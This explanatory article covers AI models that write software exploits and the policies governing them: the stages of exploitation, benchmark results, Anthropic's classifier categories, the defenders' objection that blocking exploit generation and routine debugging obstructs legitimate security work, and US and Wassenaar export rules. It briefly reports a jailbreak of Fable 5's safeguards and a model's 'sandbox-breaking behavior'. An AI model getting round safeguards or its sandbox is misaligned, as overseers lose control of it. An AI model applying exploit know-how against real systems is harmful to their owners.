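# Government restrictions on exploit-code generation by AI models

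## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the models that can write them

In exploit-code generation, an AI model writes working code that uses a flaw in software against the software's owner. Until recently, only a small number of trained specialists could write such code. Some general-purpose language models can now write code that exploits flaws in web browsers, operating systems and other programs in daily use. The companies that sell these models block most customers from using this ability, and governments have begun to restrict the models themselves.

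Someone who says that a model "hacked" a browser may mean that it described a flaw in the browser, made the browser crash, or took it over. Such claims are hard to judge without distinguishing vulnerabilities from exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain something forbidden, such as running commands or reading protected data. Most of the difficulty lies in turning a vulnerability into an exploit.

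### One flaw in five stages

Suppose a clinic runs a program that takes appointment requests over the internet. The program reserves 64 characters of memory for a patient's name and copies in each name without checking its length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data it needs.

The work starts when someone reads the program and writes down that the copying step never checks the length, that any stranger can reach this step without a password, that the flaw is therefore serious, and that the fix is to refuse long names. This is vulnerability information, and it is most of what the program's maintainer needs to repair the flaw. Finding the flaw requires reading carefully enough to notice an assumption that nothing in the code enforces. People and tools miss such assumptions for years. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic,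 describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw before one of Anthropic's models found it.

The next step is to find an input that crashes the program. For example, somebody sends the clinic an overlong name and the appointment service stops. That input is a proof of concept, which is any input or piece of code that shows a flaw is real. Finding it requires a new skill, working backwards from the faulty line to something an outsider could send that would get past every earlier check. Defenders write proofs of concept too. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had a model write proof-of-concept code to test whether flaws in its own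 systems were exploitable.

Crashing a program doesn't always show that a bug is dangerous. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, which leaves open whether an attacker could do harm with it. But sometimes the crash is itself the harm, as it would be on a firewall or a hospital server. Anthropic's researchers found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

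The third stage is gaining control over what the program does next. The overlong name, which until now damaged memory at random, must put chosen values in chosen places so that the clinic's program keeps running but does what the sender wants. Specialists do this by building "primitives", small dependable operations such as reading or overwriting one chosen piece of memory, and then combining them. An attacker also needs a way round each of the software's defences. Modern software shuffles the location of its parts in memory each time it starts, so that an attacker does not know where to aim, and browsers add a sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain any damage done inside it. The code is an exploit once it lets the sender run commands on the clinic's server or read its patients' records, even if it works only one time in ten.

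The fourth stage is a reliable exploit. An exploit that works once in ten attempts causes nine crashes, and after the second or third, somebody at the clinic will look at the logs. This work is closer to engineering than to discovery, because the code has to cope with different versions, different machines and a memory layout that changes on every run. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes stability critical for exploits that people buy and sell. They describe a flaw in V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome, for which the publicly known exploits worked only by chance. An Anthropic model wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that a specialist and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed and dropped as too complex.

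The last stage is using the exploit against a real target. The attacker has to find out which clinics run the unrepaired program, get the exploit past any monitoring, and then move from the appointment server to the machines that hold anything of value. Little of this concerns the original flaw. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) groups these skills under "agentic hacking", with reconnaissance and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next) among its examples. Weaponization covers the last two stages, making an exploit reliable and making it usable against real targets.

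Finding a flaw does not guarantee that anyone can turn it into a working exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware. The flaw let a hostile customer write into the host's memory and made it easy to crash the host, but the model that found it could not produce a working exploit. The researchers also saw no easy way to turn the FFmpeg flaw into an exploit.

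### Where models stop on the ladder

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) built a test around this progression because earlier tests tended to count a crash as success. They gave models 41 known V8 flaws and recorded how far each model got on a five-tier scale, where tier 5 is the lowest.

| ExploitBench tier | What the model has to show | Stage in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | Its input reaches the faulty lines | On the way to a crash |
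| T4 | The flawed version misbehaves or crashes where the repaired version does not | Crash |
| T3 | Controlled reading and writing of memory inside the sandbox | Partial control |
| T2 | Finding and using memory outside the sandbox | Wider control |
| T1 | Redirecting the program and running chosen code | Full control |

The highest tier on Lee and Brumley's scale is control of the program, and no tier measures an attack on a live system. Their grading program does repeat some checks with the memory rearranged, which catches an exploit that merely guessed an address. The numbering can also mislead, because Carlini and colleagues grade crashes on a five-tier scale that runs the other way, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for a complete takeover of the program's flow. On Lee and Brumley's scale, a model that reaches only tier 5 has achieved almost nothing.

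The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested in spring 2026 routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got out of the sandbox and took control. It did so on a single flaw, and it ran code of its own choosing only when it worked inside OpenAI's command-line tool. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on public sale, ran chosen code on 18 of the 41 flaws without such help. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and according to Cheng and colleagues, the benchmark's creators then checked the results and transcripts. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of how models exploit flaws over long runs, counts the runs that reach T2 or better separately because of the gap between T3 and T2.

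### Patches, CVE numbers and the time in between

When the maintainer of the clinic's program learns of the flaw, he writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The flaw will probably also get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each entry by a year and a serial number. The V8 flaw with the nearly certain exploit, for instance, is CVE-2023-6702. People use the number to make clear which flaw they mean, but it doesn't show whether anyone has an exploit. A report that "the model reproduced a CVE" may therefore mean only that the model caused a crash.

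A patch protects only those who install it, so security specialists distinguish between zero-days and N-days. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers did not know about, so no fix exists and every user is exposed. An N-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a patch, that many machines still have. If the clinic delays its update for a month, the flaw in its appointment program is an N-day for that month.

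Comparing the code before and after a patch shows where the flaw was. Lee and Brumley gave their models the patch for each flaw, so the lowest tier largely tests whether a model can read it. A zero-day has no patch to study. Carlini and colleagues also note that a model that exploits a published vulnerability may be remembering a solution from its training data. Testing on zero-days removes this doubt, because the training data can't contain a solution to a flaw that nobody knew about. N-day exploits are easier to write, but they can do great damage for as long as people are slow to update, so they are not always less dangerous.

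AI models have put pressure on both ends of this interval. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with the model, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them rather than finding them.

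### The models

The model behind most of these findings is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Anthropic gave selected organisations access under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers get comparable tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it began moving members into a broader verified-access scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

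Mythos Preview is a general model that also writes ordinary software and answers ordinary questions. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, and that the skill followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They compared it with an earlier general model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. They also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit the next morning. These are a developer's accounts of its own product, though the ExploitBench results are consistent with them. If they are right, a user no longer needs the skill that each stage requires, and a company cannot easily keep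 improving its models' programming without also improving their ability to write exploits.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and a weaker model answers the blocked requests instead. It lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5. A demonstration with Mythos 5 is therefore good evidence of what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, but it doesn't show that those safeguards fail.

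A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic uses the term "universal jailbreak" only for a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards. Lesser jailbreaks work only in narrow circumstances or take new effort for each request. Both kinds are called jailbreaks in headlines, but the difference matters a good deal when estimating the danger.

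Both models went offline within days, after a US export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using them. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic has since replaced the pair twice. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), from September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, each again describe one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes.

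Only a few products are built specifically for security work, and those from the large AI companies also rest on general models. Claude Security, Anthropic's service for scanning a customer's code and tracking repairs, lets business customers use Mythos 5.2 for that purpose even if they have not joined the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has gone further and trained a separate version of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented this version on 5 November 2026 as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities within limits the researcher sets. Access starts with selected customers whom OpenAI has approved for such work.

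Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given vulnerability on a remote machine. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown, and cautions that independent verification of the company's results remains limited.

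## Why exploit generation is guarded separately from vulnerability information

Anthropic lets Fable 5 explain security flaws, repair them and in many cases find them, but uses classifiers to stop it from writing exploits. The reasoning starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can both use a description of a flaw, but an attacker can do more with a finished exploit.

### What each side gains

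The maintainer of the clinic's program can't repair the copying step until he knows that it never checks the length of a name. Once he knows, he can write a patch to protect every clinic that installs it. An attacker who reads the same description still has most of the work to do. In its account of its safeguards after Fable 5's return, Anthropic cites a long-held view among security specialists that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. This usually means telling the maintainer before the public. Anthropic also cites the US government, which regards such disclosure as "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

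An exploit helps an attacker more than it helps the maintainer of the vulnerable software. The maintainer can write a patch without one. He may want one to convince a clinic's managers that the flaw is serious, but patients' records are no safer until the clinic installs the patch. The attacker needs an exploit to take the records, and a reliable one works against every clinic that hasn't updated.

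Anthropic makes this argument from unequal benefit mainly about ransomware and other tools that it prohibits outright. It makes a more qualified case about exploits, accepting that security professionals write them in their ordinary work. It says it blocks them because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches. A model that did this automatically would turn information published for defenders into attacks. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal tests of Mythos Preview was the model's ability to build complete attacks out of flaws, and that this was one of the main reasons for limiting its release.

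### The time and skill an exploit used to take

A published patch has always given attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Until recently, though, a specialist often needed weeks to turn the patch into an exploit, which gave defenders time to update. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry ransomware, which spread across the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in companies' remote-access equipment, took about two weeks. In 2020, the security company Mandiant analysed 25 N-days and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

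Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how long the company's models, with safeguards switched off, take to turn a security patch into a working exploit. They gave each model 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and copies of the engine from before and after each patch, but no internet access and no advisory describing the flaw. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file that web-page code should never reach and failed on the patched copy. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, who would have waited another 18 days for the fix to the flaw behind that first exploit.

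The researchers repeated the test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which they had no source code. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, while the other models wrote none that did so. The work cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 per exploit. The researchers estimated that all eight exploits would have been ready before any machine on Microsoft's automatic update service had received the patch.

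These times cover only one part of an attack. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, so an attack on someone using the whole browser would need further steps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would also still have to use the exploit against real targets. They conclude that a lone operator now needs no specialised expertise to write N-day exploits, but they tested models in an environment that experts had built and did not test novices working with a model. The results therefore support the claim about time better than the claim about skill.

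### How fast attackers move in practice

If models have shortened the time from patch to exploit, records of real attacks should eventually show it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, compares the day a flaw's CVE entry appears with the first evidence of its exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026. Google's threat intelligence group keeps its own, much shorter list, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises the group's figures up to August.

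| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from CVE entry to evidence of exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (January to June) | Garrity |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of the CVE entry | 28.93% | 23.43% (January to June) | Garrity |
| Exploited flaws on Google's list | 127 | 141 (January to August) | Help Net Security |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January to August) | Help Net Security |
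| Exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 | 75 (January to August) | Help Net Security |

Other figures from Garrity make the fall in the median less convincing as evidence of faster attacks. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of their CVE entries in the first half of 2026, close to his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The share exploited by the day of the entry also fell. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put that share at 23.6% for 2024, so the 2026 figure is a return to an earlier level. The median is a poor measure of how long it takes to write an exploit, because it includes old flaws that attackers took up late and because a CVE entry may not appear on the same day as a patch.

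Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth on their list comes from N-days. The monthly averages fit this, since the total rose by about seven a month and zero-days by only three. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to have language models study patches and published proofs of concept than to look for new flaws. Neither list records who or what wrote the exploits, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

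Attackers can start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week. But Google has seen attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate he found for all flaws. He calls the effect of AI so far "real but modest" and considers the warnings about it overhyped. He acknowledges that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a CVE entry, so the figures for 2026 will rise.

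Counts of published exploit code are an even less reliable guide. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, a sizeable increase, but it attributes much of the growth to AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which were misleading or did not work. Code labelled as an exploit is now easy to produce, which is one more reason to check whether it works.

### AI-written exploits in real attacks

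In May 2026, Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, the first confirmed case according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw let an attacker bypass the second login step in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably hindered it, and Google believes its early discovery may have prevented the attack.

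Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on 16 November 2026 that the company had found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that the operator had left exposed. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the tool uses several language models, some running on local machines, to examine popular web applications. When a developer releases a patch, the tool compares the code before and after, identifies the likely flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, all without human approval. Xiao and colleagues had tested the same process of turning patches into exploits in the laboratory five months earlier.

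The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. Traces on it suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that Russian-language comments in the code suggested a Russian-speaking developer or operator. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified of attackers using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break into organisations.

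The public evidence is thinner than her description. NDTV points out that Google did not give the number of victims, name the operator, or establish that an exploit written by the tool had led to the stolen data. An attacker did build a tool that automatically turns patches into attacks, and someone did steal data, but nobody outside Google can tell how often the tool succeeds. The tool also targets N-days. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, as saying that attackers still mostly target known, unrepaired flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale.

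The discovery supports the case for guarding exploit generation, but it also shows that the guard has a limit. A company can put classifiers in front of a model it hosts, but it can't do this for a model that runs on an attacker's own machine. Google also found people reselling unauthorised access to powerful models.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers. Prohibited use covers actions that are overtly criminal, cause very great harm or have relatively little defensive value, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use, which includes exploit development, covers work that professionals do in ordinary security tests but that deliberately imitates an attack. Low-risk dual use tends to be defensive, and benign use has little or no potential for abuse. The sample requests below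 follow Anthropic's published lists.

| Sample request | Category | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a famous flaw from years ago worked | Benign | Allow |
| Repair a flaw that a scanner has already reported | Benign | Allow |
| Take captured malware apart to learn what it does | Benign | Allow |
| List the services that an organisation exposes to the internet | Low-risk dual use | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
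| Look for flaws that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Search for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | High-risk dual use | Block until access controls improve |
| Write an exploit for a known flaw | High-risk dual use | Block until access controls improve |
| Break into a company's network in a test that the company ordered | High-risk dual use | Block until access controls improve |
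| Alter malware so that antivirus software misses it | Prohibited | Block |
| Write ransomware | Prohibited | Block |

The categories restrict honest users as well as criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software to test it, but it blocks these techniques anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Two people who start from the same malware file can also be treated differently, because taking malware apart to understand it is considered benign while debugging it is prohibited.

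None of the lists mentions proofs of concept. Suppose the clinic's maintainer wants an input that crashes the old version of his program but not the new one. He might reasonably call this debugging, or part of repairing a known flaw, both of which are benign. But the input triggers a memory error, and Anthropic expressly counts memory-corruption work as exploit development. Much of the dispute with defenders is about requests like this.

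### Finding flaws that other models cannot find

Anthropic's categories also block some vulnerability finding, not just exploitation. The blocked kind, which it calls high-uplift, is the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic's argument for letting people look for flaws assumed that they would disclose what they found responsibly. An attacker who finds a flaw that nobody else can find will keep it secret and have a zero-day that no defender is looking for. If many other models can find the same flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mostly keeps defenders from finding and fixing it.

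Part of the boundary therefore depends on what attackers can already do with public tools and other models. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it. A request can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one because competitors' models have improved, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic's entry for exploit development has no such condition, and the classifiers are meant to block it even where other models can do the same work.

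The rule is hard to apply to a request for a code review. The user doesn't know in advance whether the code contains an obvious flaw or one that experts have missed for decades, and a classifier can't tell from the request alone. Anthropic also describes the forbidden finds in one place as flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and in another as complex flaws that typically only top experts can identify. A flaw that is hard for people to find but routine for several models could meet the second description but not the first. Anyone who claims that Fable 5 broke this rule has to show what other models could find at the time, as well as what Fable 5 found.

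### The defenders' objection

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, thinks such safeguards get in the way of the people they are supposed to protect. Anthropic had privately shown her the research on Fable 5's safeguards that she and others connect with the June export-control order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the prompts in that research worked because they were defensive requests. Every day, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She argues that no developer can remove a model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

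To test the patch for the clinic's program properly, the maintainer needs a proof of concept that crashes only the old version. The same input will crash the appointment service at any clinic that has not updated. A classifier can't reliably block an attacker's request for this input and allow the maintainer's, because the two requests may be identical.

Defenders also have to decide which flaws to fix first. In August 2026, 10,740 new CVE entries appeared, and most organisations can't install every patch at once. Expert ratings help less than they used to. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the test by Xiao and colleagues as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploitation, yet Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of those 14. For one that Microsoft had rated unlikely, it wrote an exploit that took full control. A defender with the same ability could have moved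 that flaw up the list. A crash alone would not have shown how serious the flaw was, so the best evidence for ranking a flaw is sometimes a working exploit, which the classifiers block.

Attackers can use other models. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Fable and Mythos within months. In June the chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." If both are right, a safeguard deprives law-abiding users of the capability but only makes attackers change models.

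Moussouris also signed an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which appeared on 14 June, two days after the export-control order. The group, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, addressed the letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It began with 54 signatories and soon had more than 100. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, reports that they asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open and scientific process. They conceded that Anthropic's latest models were good at "weaponizing exploits", but said that other models could do this too, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 among those with equivalent abilities. They also argued that any assistant for writing secure code must be able to recognise insecure code.

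The letter is weaker evidence against the guard on exploit generation than its list of signatories suggests. Its signatories opposed an order that had taken both models away from everyone, and they credited Anthropic with trying to prevent offensive use. Someone could sign it and still want Fable 5 to refuse to write exploits. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues more radically that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, even if some attackers get them too. This assumes that defenders would repair flaws faster than the additional attackers could exploit them.

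### Context and authorisation

Anthropic does not deny that defenders need exploits, but replies that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. A tester the clinic has hired and a thief may send the same request, but only the tester has a contract. The classifier can't check the contract, and the thief can easily claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore expects to block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are acting legitimately. On this view, a defender who needs exploits should prove who he is and use a less restricted model.

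That answer works well for a bank or an established security firm, but less well for the clinic or for a volunteer who maintains a small program. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, written after the government lifted the export order, Moussouris predicts that most of the organisations that most need AI's help will never qualify for access to Mythos. They can still ask Fable 5 to explain and repair flaws, but the larger safety margin also blocks some routine coding and debugging. She wants Anthropic to drop only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or drive up computing costs. The two sides are therefore closer than they seemed during the argument over the order. They disagree mainly about patch tests, proofs of concept, and how much inconvenience an honest user should have to accept.

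Attackers blocked from using one model can switch to another, but they may lose capability by doing so. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Anthropic's publicly sold models could write some Firefox exploits with their safeguards off, but far fewer than Mythos Preview. At the time of those tests, an attacker blocked by the strongest model's classifiers would have been worse off with a weaker model. As other models catch up, attackers lose less by switching, which weakens the case for blocking exploit generation on any one model.

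Neither side has quantified its central claim. Anthropic has shown what its models can do without safeguards, but not how many attacks the safeguards have stopped or delayed. Moussouris and the letter's signatories describe work that the safeguards obstruct, but not how many repairs came late as a result or whether anyone was attacked in the meantime. To measure how much the safeguards slow defenders, researchers would need to compare how quickly similar teams rank and repair flaws with and without exploit generation. They would also need to track whether attackers give up after a refusal, spend longer on the work or move to another model. The lists of exploited flaws don't show this, because they record when an attack took place, not which model, if any, wrote the code.

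## What governments have ordered and proposed

Anthropic's four categories are company policy and bind only its own customers. Governments have used different categories. Older export rules on hacking tools treat an exploit differently from a report of a flaw, but officials wrote them before any language model could produce a working exploit. The American measures of 2026 concern whole models or "cyber capabilities" in general. A Chinese draft of October 2026 comes closer to addressing exploit generation, but it refers to malicious code rather than exploits.

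| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status | Does it separate exploits from vulnerability information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar controls on intrusion software | No company directly; member countries write them into their own law | Agreed in 2013, revised in 2017 | Yes, by exempting vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| US intrusion-software rules | Exporters under US jurisdiction | In effect since March 2022 | Yes, with the same exemptions |
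| Executive Order 14409 | US federal agencies | Signed on 2 June 2026 | Not expressly |
| Commerce Department directive | Anthropic | Issued on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June | No, it covered two whole models |
| US framework for "covered frontier models" | Developers that choose to take part | Reportedly final in August 2026, still unpublished on 13 October | Not publicly known |
| China's draft export catalogue | Exporters of technology from China | Draft of 16 October 2026; a duty to register exports already applies | In part: it separates malicious code from vulnerability discovery |

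### Export rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-treaty agreement among 42 countries to control exports of conventional weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong to it, but China does not. The members agree on lists of goods, and each writes them into its own export law.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it carries out an outsider's instructions. The overlong name does the second when it takes control of the clinic's appointment program. An input that only crashes the program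 would usually fall outside the definition.

The controls apply to systems and software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, meaning the specific information needed to write it. They don't apply to intrusion software itself. On a plain reading, a company needs a licence to export a platform that produces and launches exploits, but a traveller doesn't need one to carry a single exploit abroad on her laptop.

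The entry on technology could cover ordinary bug reports. Explaining a software flaw to a maintainer abroad may require describing how an attacker would exploit it, and that description could count as technology for developing an exploit. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the controls in May 2015, security researchers and companies objected that such reports would need export licences. The department did not adopt the proposal. American negotiators, whose technical advisers included Katie Moussouris, went back to the other members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls.

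Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to get it fixed. Incident response covers exchanging the information these people need to deal with an attack. A researcher can send the clinic's maintainer a full account of how to exploit the flaw, but she can't rely on the exemption if she sells the same account to a broker. A classifier can't apply this test because its input doesn't show where the answer will go.

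The American rules took effect on 7 March 2022 as part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They repeat the Wassenaar entries and exemptions and add a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send most of these items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is not available for embargoed countries and is much narrower for government customers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against computer systems without the owner's permission. Published software and technology generally fall outside the regulations.

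It is doubtful whether these rules cover an AI model that writes exploits. The entries do not mention AI models, and the software entry covers only software specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software. Mythos Preview fits that description poorly if, as Carlini and colleagues say, nobody explicitly trained it to hack. GPT-6 Cyber comes closer, but OpenAI presents it as a tool for finding and validating flaws.

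### Executive Order 14409

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also makes a comparison with Wassenaar. It briefs members of Congress on the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order treats advanced models, which the government wants to see early, as possible dual-use tools, much as Wassenaar treats lasers and sensors. Unlike Wassenaar's members, the order does not require licences.

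*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives instructions to federal agencies and places no duty on AI developers. Under the order, nothing in its section on new models may be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The part of the order most relevant to vulnerability information is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure may join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to find and validate software flaws, and to coordinate the search for them so that organisations do not interfere with each other's work. It is then to decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the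 patches.

All of this work is defensive, but a clearinghouse that ranks repairs may sometimes need a working exploit to tell how serious a flaw is. The order does not specify how far the clearinghouse's staff may go in validating a flaw, or whether they may have a model write exploits to do so. Funding is a more immediate problem, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds for the 2027 fiscal year.

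The order also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools may include the most capable models. Moussouris expects defenders like these never to qualify for Mythos, so the instruction could answer part of her objection if agencies carry it out.

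The order's second main element directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models reach that level. The government may share the results with developers where it thinks this is appropriate.

A developer can also offer its model for government review before release. The government may then have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and the government and developer choose together which partners get it early. This review would come before even a limited release like that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Just Security notes that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the 30 days, although press reports suggested that officials wanted time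 to find and deal with vulnerabilities before the public release.

The order does not define exploit generation or treat it separately from the discovery of flaws. A test of advanced cyber capabilities would likely include exploit writing, but outsiders can't confirm this because the test is classified. If the NSA designated a model, they would learn that it had passed some threshold, but not whether it had written a working exploit, found difficult flaws or done something else.

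The order is more definite about attackers. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer without authorisation, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. The instruction depends on authorisation here too, so it is not aimed at a tester the clinic has hired.

The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could fail if important developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. A government store of sensitive details about models and threats would also attract attackers. The order gave agencies until 1 August to define a covered frontier model. Before then, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against a single company.

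### The directive of 12 June

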